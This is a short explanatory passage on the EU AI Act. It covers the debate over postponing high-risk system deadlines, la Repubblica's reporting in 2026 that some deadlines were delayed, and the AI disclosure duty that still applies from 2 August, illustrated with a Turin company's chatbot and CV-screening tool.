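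There was a practical case for waiting, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be adequately accurate and robust, and without standards a company has to guess what an inspector will accept. But a delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for longer and rewards companies that did not prepare.

Parliament and the Council had to agree before any date could change. By mid-2026 an article in la Repubblica treated the postponement of some deadlines as a fact, which suggests that they had accepted some form of delay. The article, headlined *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* ("If Europe is chasing the US and China, it's not the AI Act's fault"), defended the law.

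Other duties kept their original date. La Repubblica's explainer that summer, *AI Act, ecco le nuove regole*, reported that most of the new rules would apply from 2 August, including the duty to disclose when an AI is speaking. The Turin company's chatbot would have to comply with that rule even if its CV tool got more time.
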